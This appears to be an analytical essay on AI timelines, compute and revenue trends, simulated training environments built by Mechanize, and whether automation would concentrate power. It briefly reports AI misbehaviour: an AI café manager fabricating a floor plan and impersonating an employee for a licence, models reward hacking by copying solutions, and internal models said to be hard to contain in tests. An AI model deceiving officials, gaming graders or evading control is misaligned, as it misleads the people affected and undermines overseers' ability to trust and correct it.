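If the total stock also grew 2.5-fold a year, it would match all human brains in about 2032 and reach Erdil's 10^26 FLOP per second in about 2035, ten years early. But the world could not afford this without a much larger economy. If chip prices halve every two and a half years, they will fall only about 11-fold by 2035, while the number of H100-equivalents would have to rise a few thousandfold. Yearly spending on chips would have to reach roughly $100 trillion, about as much as the whole world now produces in a year. The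 growth of computing power therefore has to slow within a decade unless automation first makes the economy grow explosively. This is the best reason to accept Erdil's assumption of a slowdown, even though Nvidia's revenue does not yet show one.

Counting operations may understate how much work the chips can do. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If the difference lasted, it would compound to a factor of a hundred in about eight years, enough to move Erdil's date by almost a decade.

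### Revenue per chip

In 2025 Erdil estimated that the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year for each H100-equivalent, roughly the same as world output per person. The figure had not grown since the release of ChatGPT, although AI had become far more capable. He did not expect it to rise dramatically until AI automated the entire economy, and said he would not be surprised if it fell by the end of the decade.

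Rental prices are one test of this prediction, since they reflect what customers think they can earn with a chip. The price of a given amount of computing power has usually fallen by about 30 per cent a year, so the rent for an H100 should have halved in two years. But Wiblin reported in July 2026 that it had risen by 50 per cent since December and was slightly higher than two years earlier. He suggests that the usefulness of AI is growing faster than the supply of chips. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, likewise found that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply. However, a rent close to its 2024 level also roughly fits Erdil's prediction that the value of each unit of computing would stay flat.

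Anthropic, the most successful company, earns more than his figure. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, so it earned about $1.70 for every dollar it spent. If it paid $2 an hour for an H100-equivalent, or about $17,500 a year, each would have brought in about $30,000 a year. If newer chips cost it half as much for the same computing power, each H100-equivalent would have brought in $15,000. Most of these chips did not serve customers, so those that did earned several times more.

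Average revenue per H100-equivalent worldwide could still be flat or falling. Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue is only $2,500 to $4,000 for each H100-equivalent in the world. Other companies also earn money from AI, and Epoch AI has found that the leading laboratories do not use most of the world's AI chips. But for the average to be $10,000, the whole industry would have to earn $270 billion to $440 billion a year. So far, most of the industry's growth seems to have come from installing more chips, as Erdil predicted.

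### How other forecasters changed their dates in 2026

Opinion in the field changed sharply around the beginning of 2026. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents slop and thought it would take a decade to make them work. Two months later he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Wiblin attributes the change mainly to Claude Opus 4.5, the first model that many programmers trusted with whole projects.

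In January Wiblin thought fully automated AI research was plausible by 2029 or 2030. By July he thought it plausible by 2028, a shift of about a year that he considered typical of people who follow the field closely. He cites useful agents arriving early, revenue growth, faster research at Anthropic, a jump in the abilities of its Mythos model and the modest cost of longer reasoning. In March Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works for the US government, wrote in a personal capacity that progress was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected in 2021. He considered timelines of one to four years consistent with existing trends.

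Forecasters' medians are hard to compare because they describe different milestones, and most of them allow for a wide range of dates.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks | 2030 | 80 per cent range from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ord | AI that doubles the pace of science and technology and could take over the world if misaligned | 2038 | 80 per cent range from 3 to 100 years away |
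| Erdil (2025) | AI that can do every remote job | about 2045 | 30 per cent by 2035 |

Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27 per cent chance that his milestone will arrive by then. In Forethought's essay, Ord argues that everyone should have a forecast about as broad as this, because well-informed people have disagreed for years and any of them might be right. He warns against planning for the median alone. He argues that governments should prepare for an early arrival, when they would be least ready, but that starting a new research field or writing a book could still be worthwhile if AI takes longer. The same argument applies to Erdil's forecast, which gives a 30 per cent chance for the first decade, too high to ignore.

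Wiblin still thinks full automation could take until the mid-2030s or later. One reason is AI's poor performance at work that is hard to check. An AI manager running a café in Stockholm hired two baristas and found an electricity supplier, but ordered 120 eggs with no means of cooking them, invented a floor plan for a permit application and impersonated an employee to apply for an alcohol licence. After two months, the café had $2,000 left of its original $18,000. Most new cafés also fail, so this is a partial success. But Wiblin knows of no measurement that could show whether AI's performance at messy work like this is catching up with its performance at programming or falling further behind.

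He also expects the supply of chips to become a limit. AI companies have increased their computing power partly by taking over production that used to go into phones, games consoles and ordinary computers. By about 2030 they will be using such a large share of the world's chips and memory that little will be left to take over. Factories are adding the machines that print advanced chips at only about 20 per cent a year. If AI has not automated its own research by then, Wiblin expects progress to slow, and the later dates in Erdil's range would become more likely.

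## Training AI workers with simulated jobs and experience at work

More chips alone will not produce an AI system that can run a café or lead a software project, because the system also has to learn the work. The founders of Mechanize think AI agents mainly lack anything suitable to learn from. Erdil and colleagues began by asking why engineers still had to watch coding agents closely, even though by 2025 AI models were better than most engineers at short coding tasks and had trained on more data than a person meets in a lifetime. The agents were unreliable, handled long tasks badly and could act independently only in a narrow range of situations.

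Erdil and colleagues disagree with sceptics who think AI learns so inefficiently that it needs a fundamentally different design. They point out that simple methods with huge amounts of data and computing power have repeatedly beaten handcrafted ones. They think agents now face "a data problem, not an algorithms problem", similar to trying to train GPT-4 on the text data that existed in 1980, which would have failed even with enough chips.

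*Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025) gives another example. Google's AlphaGo Zero used more computing power in training than the language model GPT-3 did, but it could only play the board game Go, because it had learned from nothing else. GPT-3 could write essays, translate and program.

The example shows that data matters, but not that today's algorithms are good enough. A person can become a competent engineer in a few years, but if AI needs thousands of years of practice to reach the same level, someone has to provide that practice.

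### Three stages of training

Erdil and colleagues expect AI to learn a job in three stages:

1. **Human examples.** The model learns from records of professionals doing the job. Without them it would fail every attempt, and reinforcement learning would have no successes to reward.
2. **Simulated workplaces.** The model practises in RL environments that reproduce more and more of what the job involves.
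3. **Experience at work.** Companies deploy the model, and it learns from its own successes and failures, as a new employee does.

An experiment at Meta supports the need for human examples. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, tried to train a small language model in a simulated science laboratory. Its success rate stayed near zero even after extensive reinforcement learning, so they first had to show it expert demonstrations. These protected the skills they covered, but the model's performance fell in environments they left out.

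The second stage needs much better simulations than AI companies had in 2025. Erdil and colleagues compared training in the 2025 simulations to learning software engineering without the internet or standard tools, and without ever working with more than two people at once. When they founded Mechanize, Barnett and colleagues wanted simulated jobs to include interruptions, changing priorities and tasks with no clear criteria for success.

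Developers now copy common workplace programs such as Slack, Salesforce and Gmail, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. They can also combine these copies so that, for example, a model writing code gets a message from a simulated colleague asking for a different feature.

### One task from prompt to grade

Every task has a prompt, an environment to work in and a grader that scores the result. A single engineer at Mechanize usually takes about a week to make a task, mostly by directing coding agents. The company's commercial tasks are confidential, but it has published a similar one, which Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu (2026) describe in *Introducing GBA Eval*. In this task, the model has to write an emulator that lets a modern computer run games made for Nintendo's Game Boy Advance console.

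1. The engineer looks for something that the best agents still do badly. New employees tend to underestimate the agents, so Mechanize advises them to make their first idea ten times harder.
2. The engineer writes the prompt and sets up the environment. For the emulator, the model has 24 hours and can run an existing, highly accurate emulator to see how a game should behave.
3. The engineer builds the grader. In this case it plays back recorded button presses on both emulators and compares the pictures frame by frame. This works because the console has no source of randomness, so the same presses at the same moments always produce the same pictures.
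4. The engineer reads many attempts to find out why models fail, and repairs the grader whenever the fault lies there.

The last step takes the most time. Few jobs have a perfect reference to compare the work against, so Mechanize usually combines automatic tests with a language model that grades the work against a list of criteria. The tests are reliable, but the prompt has to specify every detail they check. The language model is more flexible but may give the same work different scores.

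A grader can easily be unfair. In one of Mechanize's examples, the model's instructions were to "push its work to the main branch", meaning the main version of the project's code. The model made its own copy of the project and pushed its work to the main branch of that copy. The grader checked only the original and scored the work zero. A training run full of such tasks would teach a model to guess what graders check.

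Graders that are too lenient can reward cheating, known as reward hacking. For instance, a model may find the solution in a later version of the project and copy it. Barber and Denain interviewed or corresponded with 18 people at AI laboratories and environment companies, who consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality. Tasks must also be neither too easy nor too hard. The usual training method compares several attempts at the same task, so a model learns nothing if they all succeed or all fail. Several interviewees wanted tasks with at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

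A well-made task can reveal a weakness that simple tests miss. In Mechanize's *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, a discussion among its staff, Yang says that the emulators the models wrote usually start games correctly but go wrong once someone plays. The models had tested little beyond the opening screens, and none had compared their emulator with the accurate one during real play, though they could have.

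### Replication training

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, compare today's reinforcement learning with language models before GPT-3, when developers trained a separate model for each task. GPT-3 learned from such a broad range of text that it could do many new tasks after seeing a few examples. Barnett and his coauthors expect agents to become similarly adaptable once trained in thousands of different environments.

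To see how much practice that might take, they started from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. If a person needs five minutes for each, then

600,000 × 5 minutes = 3 million minutes = 50,000 hours, or about six years without a break.

This training used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. A thousand times as much, 6 × 10^26 FLOP, would be comparable to what leading companies use for pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from text. If the amount of computing per hour of human work stays the same, the model would need a thousand times as much human work, or about 6,000 years. Barnett and colleagues say this ratio could change, since developers may let models attempt each task more or fewer times, and they give 10,000 years as the likely order of magnitude.

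They compare this with the effort that went into Windows Server 2008 or the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. But their 6,000 years count every hour of the day and night, so they equal about 25,000 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year.

Engineers could hardly make enough tasks by hand. If each task represented a week of human work, the model would need about 1.25 million tasks. Mechanize, which had about 35 staff, made one task per engineer per week. At that pace, 25,000 engineers would need a year to make them all.

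The founders propose replication training as a way around this. The model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write a new program that behaves identically. Existing software is plentiful, and each program provides both a task and a way to grade the result. To succeed, a model has to read instructions carefully, notice its own mistakes and keep working for a long time instead of stopping when the result looks good enough. However, someone still has to write thorough tests, and engineers seldom need an exact copy of an existing program.

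AI has since become good at this kind of work. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, models must rebuild 25 programs without seeing the original code. The models can run the original program, and their version must match its output exactly. Epoch AI hides a third of the tests on average so that a model cannot pass by memorising answers to the visible ones.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. Epoch thinks the job would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests. Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56 per cent when it appeared, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, but every model failed the most complex tasks. Import AI (2026) reports that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30 per cent.

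Models may have seen some of the original programs during pretraining, though Epoch found successes even where its checks found no sign of memorisation. The scores also do not establish the cause of the improvement, since other kinds of training could have made models better at replication.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that replication training will be enough to automate all labour. They expect it to produce systems that can build very complex software from a precise design, but those systems might still be poor at management or at planning outside software. They see the training as a step towards a later method that they do not describe.

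### Whether broad practice produces general skill

The plan assumes that a model with enough varied practice will also handle jobs it has never practised. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models, each time in just one of five text-based environments, which included an online shop, a search engine and a simulated household. Scores rose by 15 to 79 percentage points in the environment used for training, but by only about 3 points on average in the other four.

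Training in one environment sometimes made a model worse in another. A simple grid world listed the permitted actions at every step, and a model that trained there came to rely on the list. Its score in the online shop fell from 29 to 10. Transfer worked better between similar activities. Practice with the search engine raised the same model's shopping score by 18 points, because the model learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole request.

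These results fit Mechanize's view that narrow training produces narrow skill. The evidence that more varied training helps comes mainly from puzzles. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 environments that automatically generate problems, such as sorting numbers or solving Sudoku. They set 50 aside for testing, and models did better on those 50 as the number of training environments grew. In another experiment, they took a model that had stopped improving much and trained it in all 400. Its average score on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.4 points. Continuing its original training instead raised the score by only 0.5 points, despite using over three times as much computing power.

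Variety can also matter more than quantity. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model trained on 20,000 artificial problems in four environments did better at mathematics than one trained on 25,000 real programming problems. Breadth seems to help, but these experiments used small models and mostly measured transfer from one kind of neat, checkable problem to another, which is a much smaller step than moving from Sudoku to handling an angry customer.

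*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes adding tasks under fixed rules from building worlds with different rules, and attributes agents' failures under changed rules to fixed environments. This is a problem for replication training, because even a million varied programs would share the same rule of matching the reference.

Realism may matter less than Mechanize's founders suppose. Liu and colleagues found that training a model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, prepared it better for a simulated laboratory than training it in a simulated household did, although the household looks more like a laboratory. Skills transferred best from environments that gave the model a lot of information to sort through and required long plans. Just adding irrelevant details to what the model saw improved its performance in other environments. Rich simulated workplaces would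 also provide a lot of information and require long plans, but a perfect copy of Salesforce may mainly teach a model to use Salesforce.

How well training transfers also depends on what the model has already read. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) reports strong transfer from training in mathematics, programming and science, which are common in pretraining data, and very little from abstract logic, which is rarer. If workplaces follow the same pattern, practice will transfer least to jobs whose methods nobody has written down. Besiroglu and colleagues think this unwritten knowledge is now the main bottleneck, and want experts to work full-time on training environments so that models can learn it.

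### Work that is hard to check

A script can check whether a program gives the right output, but not whether an AI system would make a good lawyer. Even in software, it is hard to judge whether other engineers will manage to maintain the code, or whether an early decision will cause trouble a year later.

In his article for Redwood Research, Greenblatt tried to estimate how much this matters. He compared software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas with tasks like METR's, which are more varied. He estimated that in early 2026, the tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate were about 20 times longer in the first group than in the second. He had expected them to be about four times longer.

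When work is easy to check, developers can reward the right behaviour in training, and the AI can write its own tests on the job and correct its work until it passes them. Greenblatt thinks performance drops most when the AI can't test its own work as it goes, even if the developer can still grade the result. Better grading in training would therefore recover only part of the lost performance. For example, an AI negotiator that had practised in a perfectly graded simulation would still have to judge for itself how a real negotiation was going.

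Greenblatt thinks such judgement improves much more slowly than agents' general abilities and barely transfers between fields, which would make Mechanize's plan less likely to work. The emulator task gives some reason for hope, because the agents could have checked their work perfectly by playing the game but didn't. Training could reward them for doing so before they declare the work finished. Mechanize also now makes tasks in which the model must question a simulated client or look for faults without a checklist.

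Another Redwood article, *Trust me bro just one more RL scale*, argues that better training environments are unlikely to speed up AI progress beyond its existing trend. New advances have often seemed decisive to people inside AI companies, while overall progress has stayed fairly steady. However, Erdil's 20-year forecast does not depend on a sudden jump in progress.

### Learning after deployment

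The simplest way for an AI system to learn from experience is to keep notes, as models could in Artificial Analysis's humanoid robot test. This does not change the model itself, which may misread its notes or fail to look at them. Greenblatt found that agents were not very good at using advice, even from a person.

Lasting improvement would require further training on records of real work, which is difficult for several reasons. Reinforcement learning usually compares many attempts at the same task, but a customer's request normally produces just one. Liu and colleagues point out that the records come from an earlier version of the model than the one being trained. Many customers never say whether the work was good. Greenblatt thinks companies generally could not afford to train at the same scale when real work uses expensive resources.

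Forgetting may be a smaller obstacle. When Xi and colleagues trained a model in the online shop and then in a crafting game, its shopping score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. After training in longer sequences of environments, the model sometimes forgot more of what it had learned in the ones that were hardest to transfer to.

For now, companies can use deployment data indirectly. Barber and Denain note that Cursor can turn records of how people use its coding tool into training tasks. This helps a later model, but the agent doing the job doesn't learn from the experience. Erdil and colleagues hope that reinforcement learning in much better environments will eventually produce models that learn as they work, but none of the experiments on transfer tested this.

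The case for broad automation depends partly on whether AI can learn most jobs in simulated workplaces. If AI can learn them only by doing them, a company needs customers in every industry, and its automated researchers cannot make rapid progress without them. But if simulations are enough, a company could prepare AI for most jobs before deploying it in any. The success of Mechanize's products would therefore weaken one of its founders' arguments against a sudden transition.

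### The market for simulated workplaces

In August 2025 the founders predicted that AI companies would soon pay a few thousand dollars for each task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, based this on the cost of the computing power:

- One attempt at a hard task would soon produce about 500,000 tokens. At $15 per million tokens, that costs $7.50.
- A training run makes 64 attempts at each task, which costs $480.
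- If developers use the task in five runs, the total is $2,400.

If a company spends $2,400 on running a task, they argue, it would be foolish to save money by buying a bad task for $100. The reasoning is sensible, but the $2,400 figure is probably too high because it is based on the $15 price that customers paid for xAI's Grok 4, not on what the computing cost xAI.

Long tasks also yield little information for the money. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that a model learns something from every token in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands or millions of tokens before it receives any feedback. In the founders' example, 32 million tokens produce 64 scores. A thousandfold expansion of reinforcement learning could therefore improve models less than the comparison with GPT-3 suggests.

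Barber and Denain's interviewees said that in early 2026 most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a few complex ones cost $20,000. A copy of a website cost about $20,000, and a good copy of a product like Slack cost around $300,000. In Mechanize's discussion, recorded a few months later, Yang said that laboratories still bought cheaper environments in bulk for training and paid more per task for evaluations, which they run repeatedly to compare versions of a model. The founders' prediction therefore seems to have been too optimistic about training tasks.

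The 1.25 million tasks in the earlier example would cost between $250 million and $2.5 billion, at $200 to $2,000 each. AI companies could afford that. Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, and OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for 2026 was about $19 billion. Quality is the harder problem. One researcher at an AI lab complained that many suppliers use AI to produce buggy copies of websites that are useless for training.

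Start-ups such as Mechanize, older data companies such as Mercor and Surge, and the AI companies' own teams supply the simulated tasks. The first tasks were in mathematics and programming, but interviewees expected rapid growth in office work, such as expense reports, spreadsheets and customer records. So AI companies are already paying to automate ordinary jobs, as we would expect if the case for broad automation is right.

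### The dispute over automating software engineering

Critics already objected to Mechanize's goal of automating all work, and some thought its decision to start with software engineering was worse. Coding agents also speed up AI research, so the company could be helping to start a software-only singularity, if one is possible.

Barnett replied that he considers a software singularity unlikely. He thinks automating software engineering would bring no extremely large gains beyond the profession's significant and growing share of what employers pay for office work. American software engineers' total pay is only about 3 per cent of Erdil's estimate for all remote work in the country.

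Greenblatt's analysis partly supports Barnett. Easily checked programming, such as building internal tools or writing experiments to an exact specification, is a limited part of AI research. Greenblatt expects AI that excelled only at such work to speed up research moderately before something else limited progress. But Mechanize is trying to teach models to handle unclear requirements and make sound decisions, and poor judgement is one of the main things that would hold them back. If Mechanize succeeds, Barnett's reply will rest mostly on the shortage of computing power for experiments, and the evidence on that shortage is weak in both directions.

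Mechanize's effect may be modest, since AI companies also build environments themselves, particularly for AI research, where they have the expertise. But any single supplier could make the same excuse. Erdil puts the chance of a software-only singularity within a decade at 10 per cent, which is not negligible if the result could be a disaster.

Barnett would defend the company even if he expected a runaway. He thinks faster AI progress would bring large medical and economic benefits to people alive today, and would not predictably cause enough long-term harm to outweigh them. Most of his critics disagree with him about the harm, so better evidence about software engineering alone would not settle the dispute.

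## Whether broad automation would spread power

The Epoch AI essay forecasts how widely AI will spread but makes no claim about the balance of power. Even if AI needs chips, data and customers from every industry, it takes several more steps to conclude that no company or country could use it to dominate the rest. Besiroglu came close to drawing this conclusion in a 2025 interview that he and Erdil gave to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. He expected "many, many organizations and companies" to carry out the transformation, so economic forces would shape it more than any one laboratory's preferences.

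### The argument step by step

In full, the argument would need these premises:

1. AI progress depends on chips, energy, data and paying customers throughout the economy. Erdil and Barnett state this themselves.
2. No single actor holds all of these. Erdil and Barnett leave this unstated, though Erdil notes in the interview that the chip industry draws on materials from all over the world.
3. Rivals stay close behind the leader. This is missing too. Erdil argues only that a year's lead might not be enough to risk a war.
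4. AI companies sell their systems to everyone. Erdil and Barnett do expect this, and think businesses will buy millions of separate agents fitted to their own needs.
5. People can see the change happening, so governments and the public react in time. Erdil and Barnett predict that the change will be visible and that public opinion will shift early, but they don't claim that anyone will react in time.

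The conclusion would be that nobody gains a decisive advantage over all the others.

The founders of Mechanize also make a comparison that seems to support this conclusion. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) point out that nobody could easily shut Microsoft down, but that Microsoft could not easily take over the world either. They expect AI systems to go through a similar stage, able to resist control in some situations but not in others. They use the comparison to argue that developers will have time to find and correct faults in AI, which is a separate question from who holds power.

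But several things restrain Microsoft. It has no army, its customers can move to competitors, and courts can fine it or break it up. Its employees can also refuse a criminal order or tell a newspaper about it. AI could remove this last restraint. Erdil told Patel that a company can choose the preferences of its AI workers, whereas it can only select among human workers. This is an advantage for automated companies, as he meant, but it also means that their owners would need fewer people's consent.

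Patel raised the East India Company as a less reassuring example. It traded in India with few British staff and relied on the local workforce, but being part of a shared economy did not stop it from ending up ruling much of the country. Erdil accepted that such cases are relevant but thought conquest often isn't worthwhile. The United States could easily invade Guatemala, for example, but would gain little and would damage norms it benefits from.

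### Use, ownership and control

Power can be very concentrated even when AI is widely used. Businesses use AI to do work, but the profits go to owners, and control belongs to whoever decides what the AI does and who has access to it.

Everyone could use AI while very few people own much of it. In a hypothetical country of 10 million adults that produces $1 trillion a year, every business, school and hospital rents AI workers from the same two companies, which together make a profit of $400 billion a year. A thousand families own 80 per cent of both companies. Each family receives $320 million a year on average, while everyone else receives about $8,000 from the remaining shares.

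If the government bought the two companies and gave every adult an equal share, worth $40,000 a year, ownership would be as widespread as use. But control would not have spread, because the companies' managers could still change how every AI worker behaves with a single update, and a minister could order them to cut off a newspaper or a rebellious city.

Free AI software would not solve the problem of ownership either. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but in Epoch AI's podcast, Erdil argues that people with capital will have little need to run their own, because they can buy what AI produces more cheaply on the market. People without capital, he argues, won't be able to pay for the power to run one.

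The concentration of AI ownership matters more if a larger share of the economy's income goes to AI. As Trammell points out in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, two firms produce 60 to 80 per cent of America's carrots, but this hardly affects inequality because carrots account for so little of the country's income. Trammell warns that highly concentrated ownership of capital as a whole would also concentrate political and military power.

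Competition might keep AI companies' profits low, but even a company that earns nothing from a model can decide who gets to use it. In December 2025 the economics blog Noahpinion raised the possibility that AI would be like solar power or airlines, which are important but earn thin margins. Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* reconsidered this in 2026, after coding agents had greatly increased Anthropic's revenue. Since then, the company has made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 but an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

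A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how the seller of an AI model can keep control over it. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Zvi, in *AI #162*, describes a "scathing" opinion and an injunction against the government in March 2026, but in September a federal appeals court upheld the designation. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Smaller customers have more reason than the American military to worry about a seller's influence.

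Who controls AI would matter even if it did exactly what its owners wanted, because people want different things. In the podcast, Erdil suggests ranking everyone by how much you endorse their values, then imagining a world in which the typical person comes from the bottom 1 per cent. Most people would find that world very bad. He uses the example to show how much human values vary, but that variation is also a good reason not to let one person or small group control the most powerful AI.

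### The supply of chips and capital

It is largely true that no single actor holds everything AI needs. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips. It uses machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and the chip designs come mostly from American companies such as Nvidia. None of these companies could equip a data centre alone, but each could fairly easily hold back everyone else, and so could the government of the country where it is based. An alliance of the right countries could therefore go ahead with AI and shut others out. Besiroglu says in the interview that the United States has access to important AI inputs, made by its allies, that China cannot get.

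The money for data centres comes from a few companies. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reports that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together they planned to spend as much as $740 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025. The 2026 total is roughly 15 per cent of the $5 trillion a year that the Epoch AI essay gives for all US capital investment, though some of the money will go abroad or into things other than AI. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Konwinski worries that such costs and the incentives of a few organisations are concentrating power without anyone having planned it.

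This concentration could reinforce itself. Erdil explains that a company with twice as many chips can run twice as many AI workers and train a better model, so the value of its AI workforce more than doubles. Besiroglu adds that new ideas in AI come mostly from laboratories with many chips, and seldom from universities. He offers this as evidence that research needs computing power, which makes a software-only singularity less likely. But if he is right, whoever has the most chips also has an advantage in research. Patel objects that OpenAI once overtook Google DeepMind with far less computing power. Having more chips therefore doesn't guarantee staying ahead, although competing now costs much more, which makes such an upset harder to repeat.

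AI might also make it easier to run a large organisation, or a whole economy, from the centre. Erdil and Besiroglu give several reasons for this, though Erdil guesses that central planning will still not be the best system:

- A central system could gather information from sensors everywhere and analyse it with a far larger model than any local manager has.
- It would need market incentives less, because the planner could train AI workers to want what the planner wants.

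But a larger economy is harder to plan. Patel's example is that Apple, with today's computers, could probably have planned the economy of the ancient city of Uruk but could not plan the modern world economy.

### How far ahead the leaders are

Public rankings suggest the leading laboratories are close together. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on Artificial Analysis' index on 28 October 2026. Three weeks later, Google's newly released Gemini 4 Neon ranked third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind.

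Rankings of public models leave out models that laboratories keep internal. In spring 2026, Zvi noted that Anthropic was keeping its new Mythos model internal until the company was ready. In November, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, which had been hard to contain or control in internal tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, 2026). It also reported that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

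Anthropic and OpenAI may still be close to each other, since both have internal models that are better than the ones they have released. But everyone else is further behind than they appear in rankings of public models. If an open-weight model is six months behind the best public model, and the best public model is six months behind the best internal one, then the open-weight model is a year behind the internal one.

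Unreleased models therefore weaken two of the premises, that rivals stay close and that companies sell their AI to everyone. If laboratories hold models back because they are dangerous, the gap is likely to widen just as AI becomes powerful enough to matter most. Commercial pressure favors release, because a laboratory with huge chip bills needs revenue and will lose customers to a competitor that releases an equally good model.

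A lead of a few months matters much more if AI can rapidly improve itself. Erdil accepts that in a software-only singularity, one person's peculiar preferences could have unusual influence. The premise that rivals stay close therefore depends partly on his doubts that such a singularity will happen.

### When growth turns a small lead into a large one

A country might gain a decisive advantage by growing faster than the others, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norms. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (Davidson, 2025) describes scenarios in which the leading country ends up with more than 99 per cent of world output.

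If a country that produces a quarter of the world's output grew by 30 per cent a year while the rest of the world grew by 3 per cent, its share would reach 77 per cent after 10 years and 97 per cent after 20, and would pass 99 per cent after about 25.

Erdil's own forecast allows for such a gap. He expects growth rates to differ mainly between jurisdictions, because some will regulate AI more strictly than others. He also thinks the United States could have explosive growth even if no other country adopted AI. Automation could then spread very widely within one country and leave the rest of the world far behind.

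Even if all countries adopted AI, an early start could become a bigger advantage over time. Suppose two identical countries follow the same growth path, one a year ahead of the other. If both grow by a constant 30 per cent a year, the leader's economy is always 30 per cent larger. If growth instead accelerates, with the first doubling of output taking five years and each later doubling taking 20 per cent less time than the one before, the leader's economy is 13 per cent larger at the start, 76 per cent larger after 20 years and almost nine times as large after 24. Some physical limit would eventually have to slow the leader down, and the follower might then catch up.

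Followers can also catch up by copying. They can study any product on the market, and a company with the best AI has good reason to sell it to foreign businesses, which can use it to develop rival products. But a commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a LessWrong discussion, expects technology to leak much less once AI does the research. A laboratory without human staff has nobody for a foreign spy to recruit, and the commenter thinks it could easily stop its AI systems from leaking.

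The Industrial Revolution suggests that copying can take a very long time. In 1800 income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's, and today it is about a twenty-fifth, according to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*. New technology reached Mali but did not close the gap.

Economic dominance would not necessarily let a country coerce a nuclear power. Erdil suggests that China's missiles of 1990, or Russia's of 1970 or 1980, might be enough to deter a modern opponent. If so, deterrence can work despite a technological gap of 35 to 55 years. Patel mentions that AI might compress a century of progress into a decade. At that pace, a lead of 3.5 to 5.5 years would create a gap that large.

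On these figures, a lead of several months is not decisive, but one of several years might be. Deterrence could fail sooner, though, if the leading country invented a reliable missile defence or a way to disable its opponent's weapons. It also doesn't protect countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor an ally willing to use them.

### Research on weapons, chips and cyber operations

One objection, made in a published reply to the Epoch AI essay, is that the work that adds most to GDP is not the work that adds most to national power. Automated research on AI, chip design, weapons and cyber operations might add little to growth but a lot to a country's power. According to the reply, competition between governments is likely to push them towards this research first.

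The Manhattan Project supports the objection. It cost about $2 billion, less than 1 per cent of American GDP in 1945, but it gave the United States the atomic bomb four years before any other country had one. Research's 20 per cent share of productivity growth does not measure results like this.

Erdil might reply with another example from the same war, which he uses in the interview to show how badly people predict the effects of new technology. Before the war, the British government expected bombing to cause hundreds of thousands of casualties within weeks, but it caused fewer than that in Britain in six years. Many bombers missed their targets at night, and firefighters saved many buildings. By Erdil's figures, the Allies later spent four or five dollars for every dollar of German capital they destroyed. A new weapon often needs a large industry behind it and years of practice before it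 changes the course of a war.

The two examples show that forecasters can err in either direction. The argument that a large industry is needed is strong for drones, missiles and chips, which factories have to produce in quantity. It is much weaker for cyber operations, because a laboratory could use chips it already owns to find weaknesses in other countries' computer systems, even if AI had spread through the rest of the economy.

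### Whether governments would react in time

People can respond only to changes they can see, and these may not be the ones that most affect the balance of power. Everyone would notice if AI replaced millions of office workers, but few people outside a laboratory or a defence ministry would know about an unreleased model or a new weapons programme.

Erdil thinks the political response to automation is hard to forecast and will vary between countries. The forum post *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* is far more pessimistic, arguing that public awareness, legislation and democratic pressure are all too slow to prevent a concentration of power. In its author's simulation, the chance to intervene ends around 2027. That date is probably too early, because it depends on how fast AI displaces workers, and American productivity figures for 2026 show no sign of mass replacement.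 Still, legislation often takes years, and explosive growth would leave less time to pass it.

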